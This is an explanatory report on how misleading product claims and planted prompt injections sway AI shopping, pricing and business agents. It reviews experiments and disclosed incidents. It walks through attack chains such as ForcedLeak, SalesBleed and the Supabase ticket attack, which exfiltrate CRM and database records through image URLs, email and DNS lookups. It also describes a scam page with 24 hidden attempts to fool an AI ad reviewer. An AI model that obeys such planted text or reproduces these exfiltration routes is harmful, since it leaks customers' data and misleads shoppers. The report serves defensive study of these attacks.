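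They showed a model two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and asked which one it would recommend. One description had an extra sentence, such as an endorsement. The researchers swapped the products' positions and moved the sentence between them, so that neither could bias the result. They define the claim's price-equivalent as

$$PE = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\},$$

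where $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the claim when that product costs a fraction $g$ more than the other. In other words, it is the smallest markup that cancels the claim's advantage.

When a sentence described a pair of headphones as a best-selling model chosen by over 10,000 customers, GPT-4o picked them in all 144 trials at equal prices. At a 12.9% markup, it picked them half the time, so the sentence offset a price difference of about $17 on a $130 pair.

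These are the price-equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the price:

| Claim | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice" | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
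| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 1.7 | Avoided | 0.0 |

The models respond to what a claim means. When a coffee machine carried a recommendation from audio experts, the effect on GPT-4o was only 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for a recommendation from relevant experts.

Buecheler and colleagues warn against reading these figures as willingness to pay, because the test had no particular user with a budget and preferences. The figures also depend on the products and the prompt. Estimates for the same best-seller claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and rewording the task changed the estimates for the strongest claims by up to about 8 percentage points.

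Comparing models is also difficult, because a price-equivalent combines the effect of the claim with the model's sensitivity to price. Amazon's Nova Micro still chose the product with the best-seller claim when it cost more than twice as much. But when two identical products differed in price by 10% and neither had a claim, it chose the more expensive one in 44% of trials. Its large price-equivalent may mostly reflect a low sensitivity to price.

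The researchers asked the reader to assume that every claim was true, so a model that favoured the endorsed product wasn't necessarily making a mistake. But the model had no way to check the claims, so a seller could have gained the same advantage by lying.

### How agents compare with people

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) directly compared agents with human shoppers. Its software, ABxLab, sits between an agent and a website and edits pages before the agent reads them. In OneStopMarket, the test shop that StakeBench also used, each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put one in the basket. In some runs, ABxLab added a "nudge" under a product's title, such as a best-seller claim, an expert recommendation or an offer of free shipping.

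The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 runs. They also recruited 30 people, who each made 50 choices between the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen:

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 17 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 13 |
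| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | −2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 89 |

Averaged across the four features, the models in Cherep and colleagues' study were swayed by 13 to 31 points, and people by about 7. But nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that agents are more easily swayed on every dimension. The gap between models and people was largest and most consistent for ratings, which moved 14 models by 34 to 81 points, even though the ratings in each pair differed by no more than 10 points out of 100.

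The human figures are imprecise because they come from 30 participants. Only the effect of nudges was statistically significant, and the true effect of ratings on people could be well above 5 points. The paper also cites a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. That result isn't directly comparable, but it also suggests that ratings affect people much less than they affect most of these agents.

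Nudges mattered more when products were otherwise alike. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, the effect of a nudge on GPT-5 rose from 13 points to 53. People may behave similarly. A student thesis by Shulman describes research in which popularity claims had more influence on people with no strong initial preference. A marketplace with thousands of kettles has many near-ties, so agents will often face choices that a badge can decide.

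A large lead in rating or price didn't help a product much more than a small one. A dishonest seller may therefore need to buy only enough fake ratings to get slightly ahead of the closest competitor.

Shoppers can reduce some of these effects by stating their preferences. When the prompt added that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of nudges almost disappeared. When it added that the user valued them highly, the agents followed the nudges almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. So a stated preference tends to turn the effect on or off rather than adjust it gradually, and it protects only against tricks the shopper has thought of.

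Product order also mattered, but the direction of the effect varied. When ratings were equal, most models that responded to order preferred the product they saw second. Buecheler and colleagues found a preference for the first product, which GPT-4o chose in 56% of trials overall and about 65% when the claims were weak. The results may differ because one test used separate tabs and the other put both products in a single prompt.

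### False prices and stock levels

There is little evidence on false prices and even less on false stock records. The largest test of a fake deal comes from a trade columnist. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) tested nine models on Christmas shopping in 6,156 runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, and only Claude Opus never bought it. If each model did the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

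This large difference between models suggests that a shopper's choice of agent matters. But this is one practitioner's test, and its headline rate depends on which nine models he chose and what he considered an obvious fake. A real seller would try to make the deal plausible, for example by claiming that a $45 kettle used to cost $90. Claude Opus might accept that claim, and the other models might accept it more often than they accepted Manic's deal.

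In a case involving a live assistant, a writer for F-Secure asked ChatGPT about a sweater from a scam shop's advertisement. ChatGPT repeated that the price had fallen from $199 to $59.99 in a retirement sale and that only six were left. It also mentioned some bad reviews and suggested paying by credit card. The writer had described the sweater and given part of the shop's name, so ChatGPT was passing on false claims about a shop the user had already found. Chatbots also bring up dubious shops without such help. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test by the company Podqi in which only 9% of the answers that showed a risky site warned the shopper away from it.

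A false "was" price may be safer for the seller than a false current price. The shop's own checkout should expose a false current price, but nothing there contradicts the claim that a $45 kettle once cost $90.

In the main comparison by Buecheler and colleagues, the claim that only a few items were left was worth no more than 2% to any model. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet chose the product with this claim only 19% of the time. The researchers tested only one sentence, so other wordings might work better. Scarcity claims are common in online shops, but they seem to be one of the weaker ways to influence an agent.

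A false record that a rival's kettle is out of stock could do far more damage, because it would give the agent good reason to rule that kettle out. None of these studies tested this. The attacker would need access to the rival's stock data or to software that handles it, which is harder to get than a reviewer's account. But the false record could also be harder to catch, because the agent may never try to buy a kettle listed as sold out, whereas trying to buy one wrongly listed as in stock would reveal the error.

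### Persuasion compared with commands

A seller can also repeat a message throughout the agent's search. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this as one of several attacks that build up over many steps. They told a shopping agent to keep costs down, then planted text praising quality and premium brands in search results and product pages.

In one example, the user wanted a quick-drying T-shirt in a certain size and colour for less than $70. Without planted text, the agent bought one for $13.71, the lowest price it had seen. After reading planted text that claimed, among other things, that premium shirts last three times as long, it bought a "Pro" version for $49.99. That was under the user's limit, so a spending cap wouldn't have blocked the purchase.

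This type of attack succeeded in 79% of cases against GPT-4o and 74% against GPT-5.1, but only 16% against Gemini 3 Flash and 5% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates reflect more than persuasion, because some of the planted text was disguised as an update from the user or openly overrode the instruction to save money.

When Jiang and colleagues added a classifier trained to find malicious instructions, the attack success rate against GPT-5.1 fell from 74% to 8%. The classifier evidently detected most of the text that had worked. It made no difference to the success rates against Gemini and Claude, possibly because the cruder text already failed on those models and the attacks that still worked were ones the classifier couldn't detect.

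*Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft Research study (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), compared misleading data with prompt injection more directly, in a simulated market where AI agents represented both customers and businesses. Some businesses used fake credentials, invented popularity claims or scare stories about competitors, while others used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. With prompt injection, GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. Only the two small models paid noticeably more to businesses with fake credentials or popularity claims.

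Commands therefore worked better than persuasion on the models that obeyed them. But the most effective injection also contained false claims, including that rival restaurants had closed or were under investigation. An agent that ignored every command in the text might still avoid those restaurants because of these claims.

Claude Sonnet 4's resistance is surprising, because it was the most easily swayed of the 17 models in ABxLab on average across all the features. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Customers in the Microsoft market wanted particular dishes and amenities at the lowest price, so an award was irrelevant to the request, whereas the ABxLab agents had to decide which product was better. If that is the reason, a shopper who asks for a 1.7-litre kettle quieter than 60 decibels is better protected than one who asks for a good kettle, as long as the seller states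 the noise level truthfully.

### Agents that set prices

Misleading data can also affect AI agents that merchants use to set prices. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated markets in which two or three competing firms each used a language model to set prices for 300 rounds. One firm could alter how market data appeared to a rival's agent, without changing the underlying figures or giving instructions. It could write $1.47 as 147 cents, list the firms in a different order, or add a sentence of commentary.

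They measured the outcome with an index based on average profits across the firms:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{NE}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{NE}}.$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit over the last 50 rounds, $\pi^{NE}$ is the profit each firm would make under normal competition, and $\pi^{M}$ is the profit it would make if the firms acted together as a monopoly. An index of 0 matches competition, 1 matches monopoly, and a negative index means the firms earn less than they would under normal competition.

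A sentence about stagnation and weakening demand had the largest effect. In two-firm markets, it lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88 with GPT-4o and from 0.72 to −0.41 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Demand in the simulation never changed, so the sentence was false. Neutral sentences in the same place had much smaller effects, which suggests the agents were responding to the bad news and not just to extra text.

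Format and order had mixed effects. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, changing the number format raised the index by 1.28 on average, and changing the order raised it by 0.99. Spelling out prices in words barely affected GPT-4o, but listing them from lowest to highest cut its index by 0.67.

The effect then spread to firms whose data nobody had altered, because they saw the targeted agent's new price and responded to it. The other firm's price moved 83% to 99% as far as the target's in two-firm markets, and competitors' prices moved 65% to 99% as far in three-firm markets. A firm could therefore lose money because of a false sentence that only its competitor's agent had read.

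The attacker is one of those competitors, so it may lose money too, while shoppers pay less. The attack makes most sense for a firm that can survive a price war longer than its rival. Lee and Park found no evidence that companies do this now, but they suggest the attack could come through a company that supplies price data or market commentary. Deleting the commentary brought GPT-4o's index back up to 0.08, but a merchant that deleted all commentary would also miss genuine news about demand.

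### Is this just advertising?

Misleading data is arguably an old problem that now affects agents as well as people. Sellers have long called their products best sellers. Agents are supposed to consider ratings, prices and expert opinions, so an agent that takes a true claim into account may be doing its job well. If a claim is false, laws against fake reviews and deceptive trading can apply whether the reader is a person or a machine. Some tricks also don't work on agents. For example, restating a percentage as a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o's choices.

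But some of the weaknesses have little to do with persuasion. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose a product because its tab came first, which human shoppers don't usually do. In the Microsoft market, agents tended to accept early offers, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did, and a business could exploit this without making any claims.

Sellers can also test a pitch more easily on a model than on people. A slogan that works on one person may not work on the next, but a seller can try hundreds of versions on a popular model before publishing any, then use the best one on every shopper whose agent runs on that model. When Buecheler and colleagues scored nine claims and retested the best one, it was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. On a $45 kettle, that would be about $6. Results from Allouah and colleagues suggest that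 a model update might erase this advantage, but running the tests again costs little.

The shopper may also never see the claim. If they receive only the agent's recommendation, they can't discount a phrase like "number one best seller" as they could if they read the kettle's page themselves.

The advertising comparison works best for badges and slogans, which influenced about half of the ABxLab models less than they influenced people. Ratings fit it least well, because a lead too small to matter much to a person could almost decide an agent's choice. A marketplace that wants to protect agents from misleading data would therefore do better to tackle fake ratings before sellers' promotional wording.

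## What incidents have been documented?

Most of the attacks described so far took place in test shops and simulated markets. Outside them, researchers have repeatedly shown that planted text could make agents built on commercial products give away customer records. Security companies have also found instructions for AI agents on live websites, some written by ordinary businesses. But none of the cases below includes a confirmed theft or unwanted purchase involving a real shopper. There is good evidence that the flaws exist and that people try to exploit this kind of weakness, but very little on how often they succeed.

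### ForcedLeak

Noma Security described one of the clearest cases in September 2025. It involved Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Companies use Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) software to keep records of customers and potential customers, called "leads". Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website, where anyone can fill it in, and saves each submission as a lead.

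Noma needed a field with room for detailed instructions and chose the description. It holds up to 42,000 characters, or about 7,000 words, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, sets out the attack, quoting Noma's report:

1. The attacker submits the form with instructions in the description field. Salesforce saves it like any other lead.
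2. Later, an employee asks Agentforce about the lead. Noma used a request that a salesperson might plausibly make while working through new enquiries.
3. Agentforce retrieves the lead, reads the description, and carries out the attacker's instructions along with the employee's request.
4. Following those instructions, it searches the CRM for information about other leads.
5. It adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains the stolen information, so the attempt to load the image sends that information to the attacker's server.

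The planted text was a short list of questions. Willison's *ForcedLeak* shows that one asked for the leads' email addresses and another was a harmless question about mixing colours. Noma had already found that Agentforce would answer general questions unrelated to Salesforce data, which suggested that nothing confined the agent to its job.

The last step should have failed, because Salesforce's interface would load images only from approved sites. But one approved domain had expired and was on sale for about $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anyone who bought it would control a site that Salesforce already trusted. Noma considered the expired domain essential to the attack, since the data could not have been sent out any other way.

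Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the expired domain, and on 8 September it began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output. These changes blocked the route by which data could leave, but text from a public form could still reach the agent, and the agent might still obey it. Noma also advised companies to check their existing leads for suspicious entries, which the output restrictions don't remove from the database.

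The agent in this case was an internal one used by sales staff. The attacker never interacted with it directly and reached it only through data that came from outside. A merchant could have tested its public chatbot thoroughly and still leaked its customer list through a back-office assistant that it considered safe because only employees used it.

ForcedLeak scored 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which rates how easy and damaging an attack would be, not whether anyone has carried it out. Marketing can obscure this difference. For example, Varonis' *ForcedLeak and the Future of AI Agent Security* (2025), last updated seven weeks after Salesforce's fix, called the exploit "operational, scalable, and actively exploitable". Martin's account, which includes statements from both Noma and Salesforce, mentions no victim.

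### The same entrance, different exits

In April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, disclosed PipeLeak, a similar flaw in Agentforce. The attacker again wrote instructions in a public lead form, without logging in. This time the agent sent the data out by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported that a single form could lead to a bulk export of records.

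Capsule found a similar flaw, ShareLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies also use to build agents. An attacker could fill in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, with text that triggered actions connected to the agent and sent customer data to the attacker's email address.

Both companies patched their products, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Salesforce also pointed to a default setting under which a person confirms email actions, as reported in Claw Times's summary of VentureBeat's coverage. This check helps only if the person notices a problem with the email, and an employee who approves dozens of routine messages a day may miss it.

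STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the Microsoft flaw as not exploited. It also gives a forecasting model's estimate of a 1.4% chance that someone would exploit the flaw in the following 30 days. That was higher than the model's estimates for about 70% of known vulnerabilities.

In September 2026, a year after ForcedLeak, researchers disclosed more weaknesses in Agentforce under the name SalesBleed. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* ("One malicious lead against the whole CRM"), the planted instruction sat in a lead until an employee asked the AI to process the record. Noma had also planted its instruction in a lead, but the way the data got out had changed again. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the data left through DNS, the system that finds the server behind a web address.

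Attackers can steal data through DNS because looking up a hostname sends a message even if nothing loads afterwards. An attacker who owns a domain can run the server that answers lookups for it. If the agent puts a customer's details into a hostname on that domain and something looks it up, the details appear in the attacker's logs. Restricting which images can load won't necessarily prevent the lookup.

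Within about a year, researchers got data out of Agentforce through an image, an email and an address lookup, and each time the malicious text came in through a lead. Blocking routes out for data is still worthwhile, because it makes each attack harder and limits what a careless attacker can take. But an attacker can still use any route the company has missed.

### Email to a service agent

ForcedLeak and SalesBleed needed an employee to ask about the planted record. A merchant's service agent may not need an employee to prompt it, because it starts work whenever a customer writes. In 2025, Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that secures AI agents, built a replica of a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio and sent it emails containing instructions. The replica gave away company data, according to *AgentFlayer*. Nobody at the company would have had to click or approve anything.

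Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft in February 2025, and Microsoft rated it critical and fixed it within two months. The researchers described the fix in a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Microsoft hadn't explained the details, but the researchers' tests suggested that the fix mainly used a classifier to recognise malicious prompts and block the kind of text they had sent. They warned that the fix didn't make such agents safe.

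Of the flaws in this section, this one is the closest to what a retailer faces every day. A shop can close a lead form or shorten the description field, but it can't stop customers from sending long, odd emails about missing parcels. However, the test used a replica, so it shows what one configuration allowed, not what any particular company's agent would have done.

### A support ticket and a database

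A support ticket can also reach an agent that isn't used for customer service. In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase, which hosts databases for software developers. Supabase lets developers connect an AI coding assistant, such as Cursor, to their database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models access to tools and data. The assistant can then read and change the database.

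General Analysis imagined a company that stores its support tickets in the same database as its secrets. Pomerium, which sells access controls, sets out the permissions of the three parties:

- The customer can create a ticket and add messages to it, but can't read anyone else's data.
- The human support worker can read and answer tickets, but can't open the sensitive tables.
- The developer's AI assistant has a special role that bypasses the database's row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each user can see.

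An attacker posing as a customer files a ticket containing instructions for an AI assistant. The support worker can read it without doing any harm because they have no access to the secrets. Then the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. Willison explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that Cursor may treat the planted message as a command, run database queries that nobody requested, and copy the secrets into the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

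Every query came from an assistant that had permission to make it, so none violated the database's access rules. This fits the "confused deputy" idea described earlier. It also shows why a merchant can't judge a ticket's risk by looking only at the agent meant to answer it.

Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. In the Supabase case, a single connection provided all three, and the ticket system carried both the attacker's text in and the private data out.

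In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase accepts that an attack like this could work with Cursor and a default MCP connection. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the company said it planned to add finer control over what the model can read or write, clearer warnings, and a model to detect injection attempts. It also complained that General Analysis hadn't followed its disclosure process or answered its messages. The attack was a demonstration in a database the researchers had set up themselves, so no real company's customers were at risk.

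The table compares the cases that involved stored forms or tickets:

| Case | Where the attacker writes | What the agent can reach | How the data leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Public sales form | Leads in the CRM | Web address of an image |
| PipeLeak | Public sales form | Leads in the CRM | Email |
| ShareLeak | SharePoint form | Customer data and connected actions | Email |
| SalesBleed | Sales lead | CRM data | DNS lookup |
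| Supabase demonstration | Support ticket | The whole database | A reply in the ticket |

### A retailer's shopping assistant

Only one of the disclosed flaws was in a live shopping assistant. The security company Rein Security attacked a major retailer's assistant and withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the attack came through the app's search field and an outside web page, not through listings, reviews or other stored shop data.

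The assistant's main chat box had a filter to limit conversations to shopping, but the search field had weaker checks. A product comparison feature also fetched pages from other websites, so the researchers could feed it a page of their own. They reported that they could eventually run their own code on the assistant's backend. Rein told the retailer about the flaws in March 2026 and said they remained unfixed on 16 July. Outsiders can't check the account because the retailer is unnamed. Merchants still have reason to check whether their own assistant reads the open web, since a dishonest competitor could own one of the pages.

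A planted review can make an agent buy a product without telling it to. FPT IS's *Agent Data Injection* describes research published in July 2026 by a team from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a product's reviews, and a fake review makes the agent click "Buy Now". The review corrupts a small fact that the agent relies on, such as which button has which ID, without changing the agent's task. An agent trained to ignore commands in reviews might still make this mistake, because the click would still appear to be part of what the user asked for. The example comes from research, not a reported fraud, but the attack needs only an ordinary reviewer's account.

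### Planted prompts on live websites

Security companies have searched the web for instructions aimed at AI to find out whether anyone has tried these attacks outside of researchers' demonstrations. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers two such studies from April 2026, by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google used a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages crawled per month, mainly from static websites such as blogs and forums.

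The most detailed survey is *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks. It identified 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing planted text, but 37.8% of the cases put the instruction in plain view. About 85% relied on what Unit 42 calls social engineering, such as posing as an administrator or presenting the command as a security update. About three-quarters of the pages had just one planted prompt.

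The most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. One page included an instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times. Destroying data came second, at 14.2%, and getting past an AI content moderator third, at 9.5%. Much of this looks like jokes or protests by people who don't want bots reading their sites. Khodayari and Acharya describe planted prompts as a growing source of tension between automated readers and website owners.

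Other pages had a commercial purpose, and some of them sought money directly:

| Type of site | Where the text was | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Page selling running shoes for $45 | Placed off screen | An immediate purchase, preferably by credit card |
| Spa in Costa Rica | Shrunk and coloured to match the page | Praise only, and claims of advantages over competitors |
| Imitation of a betting site | Visible at the foot of the page | A recommendation as the only trusted source |
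| AI service | In a script | A subscription to its paid plan |
| Archive of 3D models | In the page's metadata | A donation through a payment link |
| Two sites with similar names | Hidden by a display rule | A $5,000 payment to a PayPal account |

The shoe page is the nearest equivalent to the kettle listing, but its hidden text mentions a test, so it may be an experiment and not a working fraud. The payment requests would fail against any agent that had no saved card or that asked its user before paying. The spa's request is more realistic because an assistant could follow it without spending anything, and the traveller who asked for advice might never suspect anything.

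Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information on which attacks worked. Its percentages break down the planted prompts it detected. They don't show what share of the web contains such text or how many agents have read it.

### An advertisement for military glasses

The most elaborate page in the survey, first reported by Unit 42 in December 2025, targeted an AI system that checks advertisements. Human visitors saw an ordinary scam selling "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Some used tiny or transparent text, others used encoding or several languages, and one assembled the instruction only after the page had loaded, to escape an early scan.

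The scammer labelled many of the attempts in the code by method, which suggests they were working through a list of known tricks. Text extractors differ in what they drop, so a page with 24 versions is more likely to get one through.

Unit 42 called this the first attempt to evade AI ad review that it had observed. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad checker. The incident is good evidence that a scammer thought the attack was worth trying, but it doesn't show whether the attack worked.

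If a marketplace uses a language model to screen listings or reviews, text that fools the model can put harmful content in front of every agent that reads the site, whereas a planted review that fools one shopper's agent affects one purchase. The content would also look more trustworthy because it had passed a check.

### Companies that want to be remembered

Ordinary businesses have planted prompts too. Microsoft (2026) reported in February on a practice it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products.

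The method relies on a button labelled something like "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the article, as the user expects, but it also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. The most aggressive examples added whole passages of marketing copy.

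Unlike a planted review, a prompt filled in by a link arrives as the user's own message. Models learn to give little authority to text they find, such as reviews, but the assistant has good reason to follow this prompt, since people often ask assistants to remember their preferences. Even a model that ignored every instruction in web pages could still follow a malicious prompt delivered this way.

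The effect could also last much longer. Suppose a kettle maker puts such a button on its descaling guide. A reader clicks it in March and asks for a kettle recommendation in October. If the assistant saved the instruction, it may favour that brand, and the reader is unlikely to connect the advice with the button. Microsoft adds that an assistant that has learned to treat a website as authoritative might also give extra weight to comments that strangers have posted there.

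Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate these buttons, including a software package and website plugins. Sellers advertise the tools as a way to build a presence in an AI's memory. A marketing department could therefore adopt the technique without thinking of it as an attack, and perhaps without knowing how it works.

The prompts' effects are less clear. Microsoft found that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported effects. It has also added protections to Copilot, its own assistant. The figure of 50 counts different prompts, not clicks, so it may represent a handful of readers or many thousands. The count also covers only links in emails, although most such buttons are probably on websites.

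### A cloud service that questioned its customers' agents

In December 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud admitted to sending instructions to its customers' AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an agent to run ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries returned errors containing English text addressed to the agent.

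The text was presented as part of a verification process. It contained requests for the computer's login name, an email address, the public IP address, and the agent's name, model, task, instructions and available tools. The developer pointed out that his queries required none of this information.

Alibaba Cloud said that the agent's frequent calls had triggered a rule against suspected abuse, and that the company wanted the information only for security. It promised to stop returning such countermeasures in the form of prompts. The frequency of the calls doesn't fully explain the incident, because the developer later got the same text after a single request, though another forum user couldn't reproduce this. There is no sign that any agent handed over the data, and the company hasn't said whether it received any.

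The developer checked that the response came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. That made a tampered copy of the tool an unlikely explanation, although the checks came from one person's machine. The incident also shows the limits of trusting a source because of its identity. A merchant's agent that reads stock levels from a supplier's system would normally treat the supplier as reliable. A certificate would confirm that the data came from the supplier, but not that it was free of instructions serving the supplier's interests.

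Alibaba Cloud apparently wasn't trying to steal from its customers, and many site owners who plant text against bots would also call it self-defence. But if companies routinely plant instructions for unwanted agents, agents will encounter such text from respectable businesses as well as criminals. That would make it harder for anyone monitoring an agent to tell attacks from self-defence.

### Has anyone lost money or data?

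None of the cases above involved a confirmed loss. Noma, Capsule, Zenity, General Analysis and Rein were running tests, and the surveys by Unit 42 and Microsoft recorded attempts. Neither survey describes a seller who planted instructions in a marketplace listing or review. The shoe page, the spa and the advertisement for military glasses come closest, but all three were on separate websites rather than on a marketplace that screens what sellers write.

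Criminals have stolen the same kind of data by simpler means. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot, to copy records from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of businesses. The tokens let them in directly, so they planted no text and didn't need to fool a model. Attackers with such access have little reason to put malicious text in a form and wait for an employee to read it.

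The Drift case also shows that large thefts of customer data tend to become public. Companies often have a legal duty to notify the people affected, and thieves may advertise the data or demand a ransom. If planted text had already caused many thefts on that scale, some would probably be publicly known.

A biased recommendation is far less likely to be discovered, because the shopper may be satisfied and the seller who loses out sees only slightly lower sales, which could have many causes. Even the company running the agent may not notice, since its logs record what the agent read and did but not which sentence influenced the recommendation. Breach laws also don't require anyone to report a biased recommendation.

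A simple calculation shows how little silence would prove. Suppose each incident has a probability $p$ of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ incidents produce no report at all is

$$P(\text{no reports}) = (1-p)^n.$$

The table gives the number of incidents at which this chance falls to 5%. With fewer incidents, having no reports wouldn't be surprising.

| Share of incidents that become public | Incidents needed before silence is surprising |
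|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |

Nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public, but it is probably much higher for stolen databases than for biased recommendations. If only one biased recommendation in 1,000 became public, a couple of thousand could occur without a single report.

Researchers' counting methods also miss some cases. Google's study looked mainly at static websites, while marketplaces usually build their pages on request. Support tickets and sales forms are private, so web crawlers can't read them. Claw Times reports that when Microsoft gave ShareLeak an official vulnerability number, Capsule called the decision "highly unusual" for a prompt injection flaw in an agent platform. If most such flaws never get a number, the standard vulnerability databases will undercount them.

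### How common are real attacks?

There are also good reasons to think successful attacks on shopping agents really are rare. Agents still place very few orders, so there has been little money to steal through them. Dishonest sellers can keep using fake reviews, which influence both people and agents. Many of the prompts planted on websites are crude, and current models usually ignore such text. Security companies benefit from making the danger sound greater, since most of them sell protection against it.

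Microsoft examined one channel for two months and found 31 companies trying to win recommendations from AI assistants. Free tools make the method available to any business with a website. Promotion by otherwise legitimate companies is therefore probably the most common form of poisoning today, although nobody has measured how much it changes what assistants recommend. Data theft through forms and tickets seems much rarer, but a single success could expose a company's whole customer list.

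Marketplaces could reduce some of this guesswork by searching their own listings and reviews, which outsiders can't examine in full, and publishing how many contain text addressed to AI agents. Microsoft found its 50 prompts through a similar search of links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", and it published the queries so that other companies could run them.

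## How much do filters and model training help?

Besides searching for telltale words, a marketplace can screen every record with a detector, a model that classifies text as clean or as an attack, before any agent reads it. Another common defence is to train the agent's model not to follow instructions that arrive in data. A company can use both a detector and this training, but they mainly target planted instructions, so neither would do much about two hundred fake ratings.

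### What detectors caught

Yin and colleagues tried three ready-made detectors on the listings from their pipeline experiment. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard mainly screen for harmful content, such as instructions for violence. Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller model from Meta, screens for prompt injection. The researchers also made a fourth detector by training Prompt Guard further (fine-tuning it) on attacked and clean listings from 104 product searches. They then tested all four on listings from other searches.

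Their main measure, F1, combines two others. Precision is the share of flagged listings that really contain an attack, and recall is the share of attacked listings that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, but its precision is poor when most listings are clean. The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus the precision.

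These are the F1 scores, in percent. In all but the last column, half of the listings contained an attack:

| Attack | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, about one listing in ten attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override text | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 79.2 |
| CORE, reasoning style | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 85.2 |
| CORE, review style | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 | 84.4 |
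| Tree of attacks | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 78.9 |
| Three gradient methods | 21.4–73.8 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–80.6 | 90.4–98.6 | 76.2–82.6 |

Prompt Guard was good at spotting override text, which contains obvious commands, but it missed CORE almost completely. CORE was also the most effective attack in the full pipeline, so the ready-made detectors failed against the attack a marketplace would most need to catch. Judging by its scores, Llama Guard flagged about 6% of the listings with CORE's reasoning text and about 8% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than flagging listings at random.

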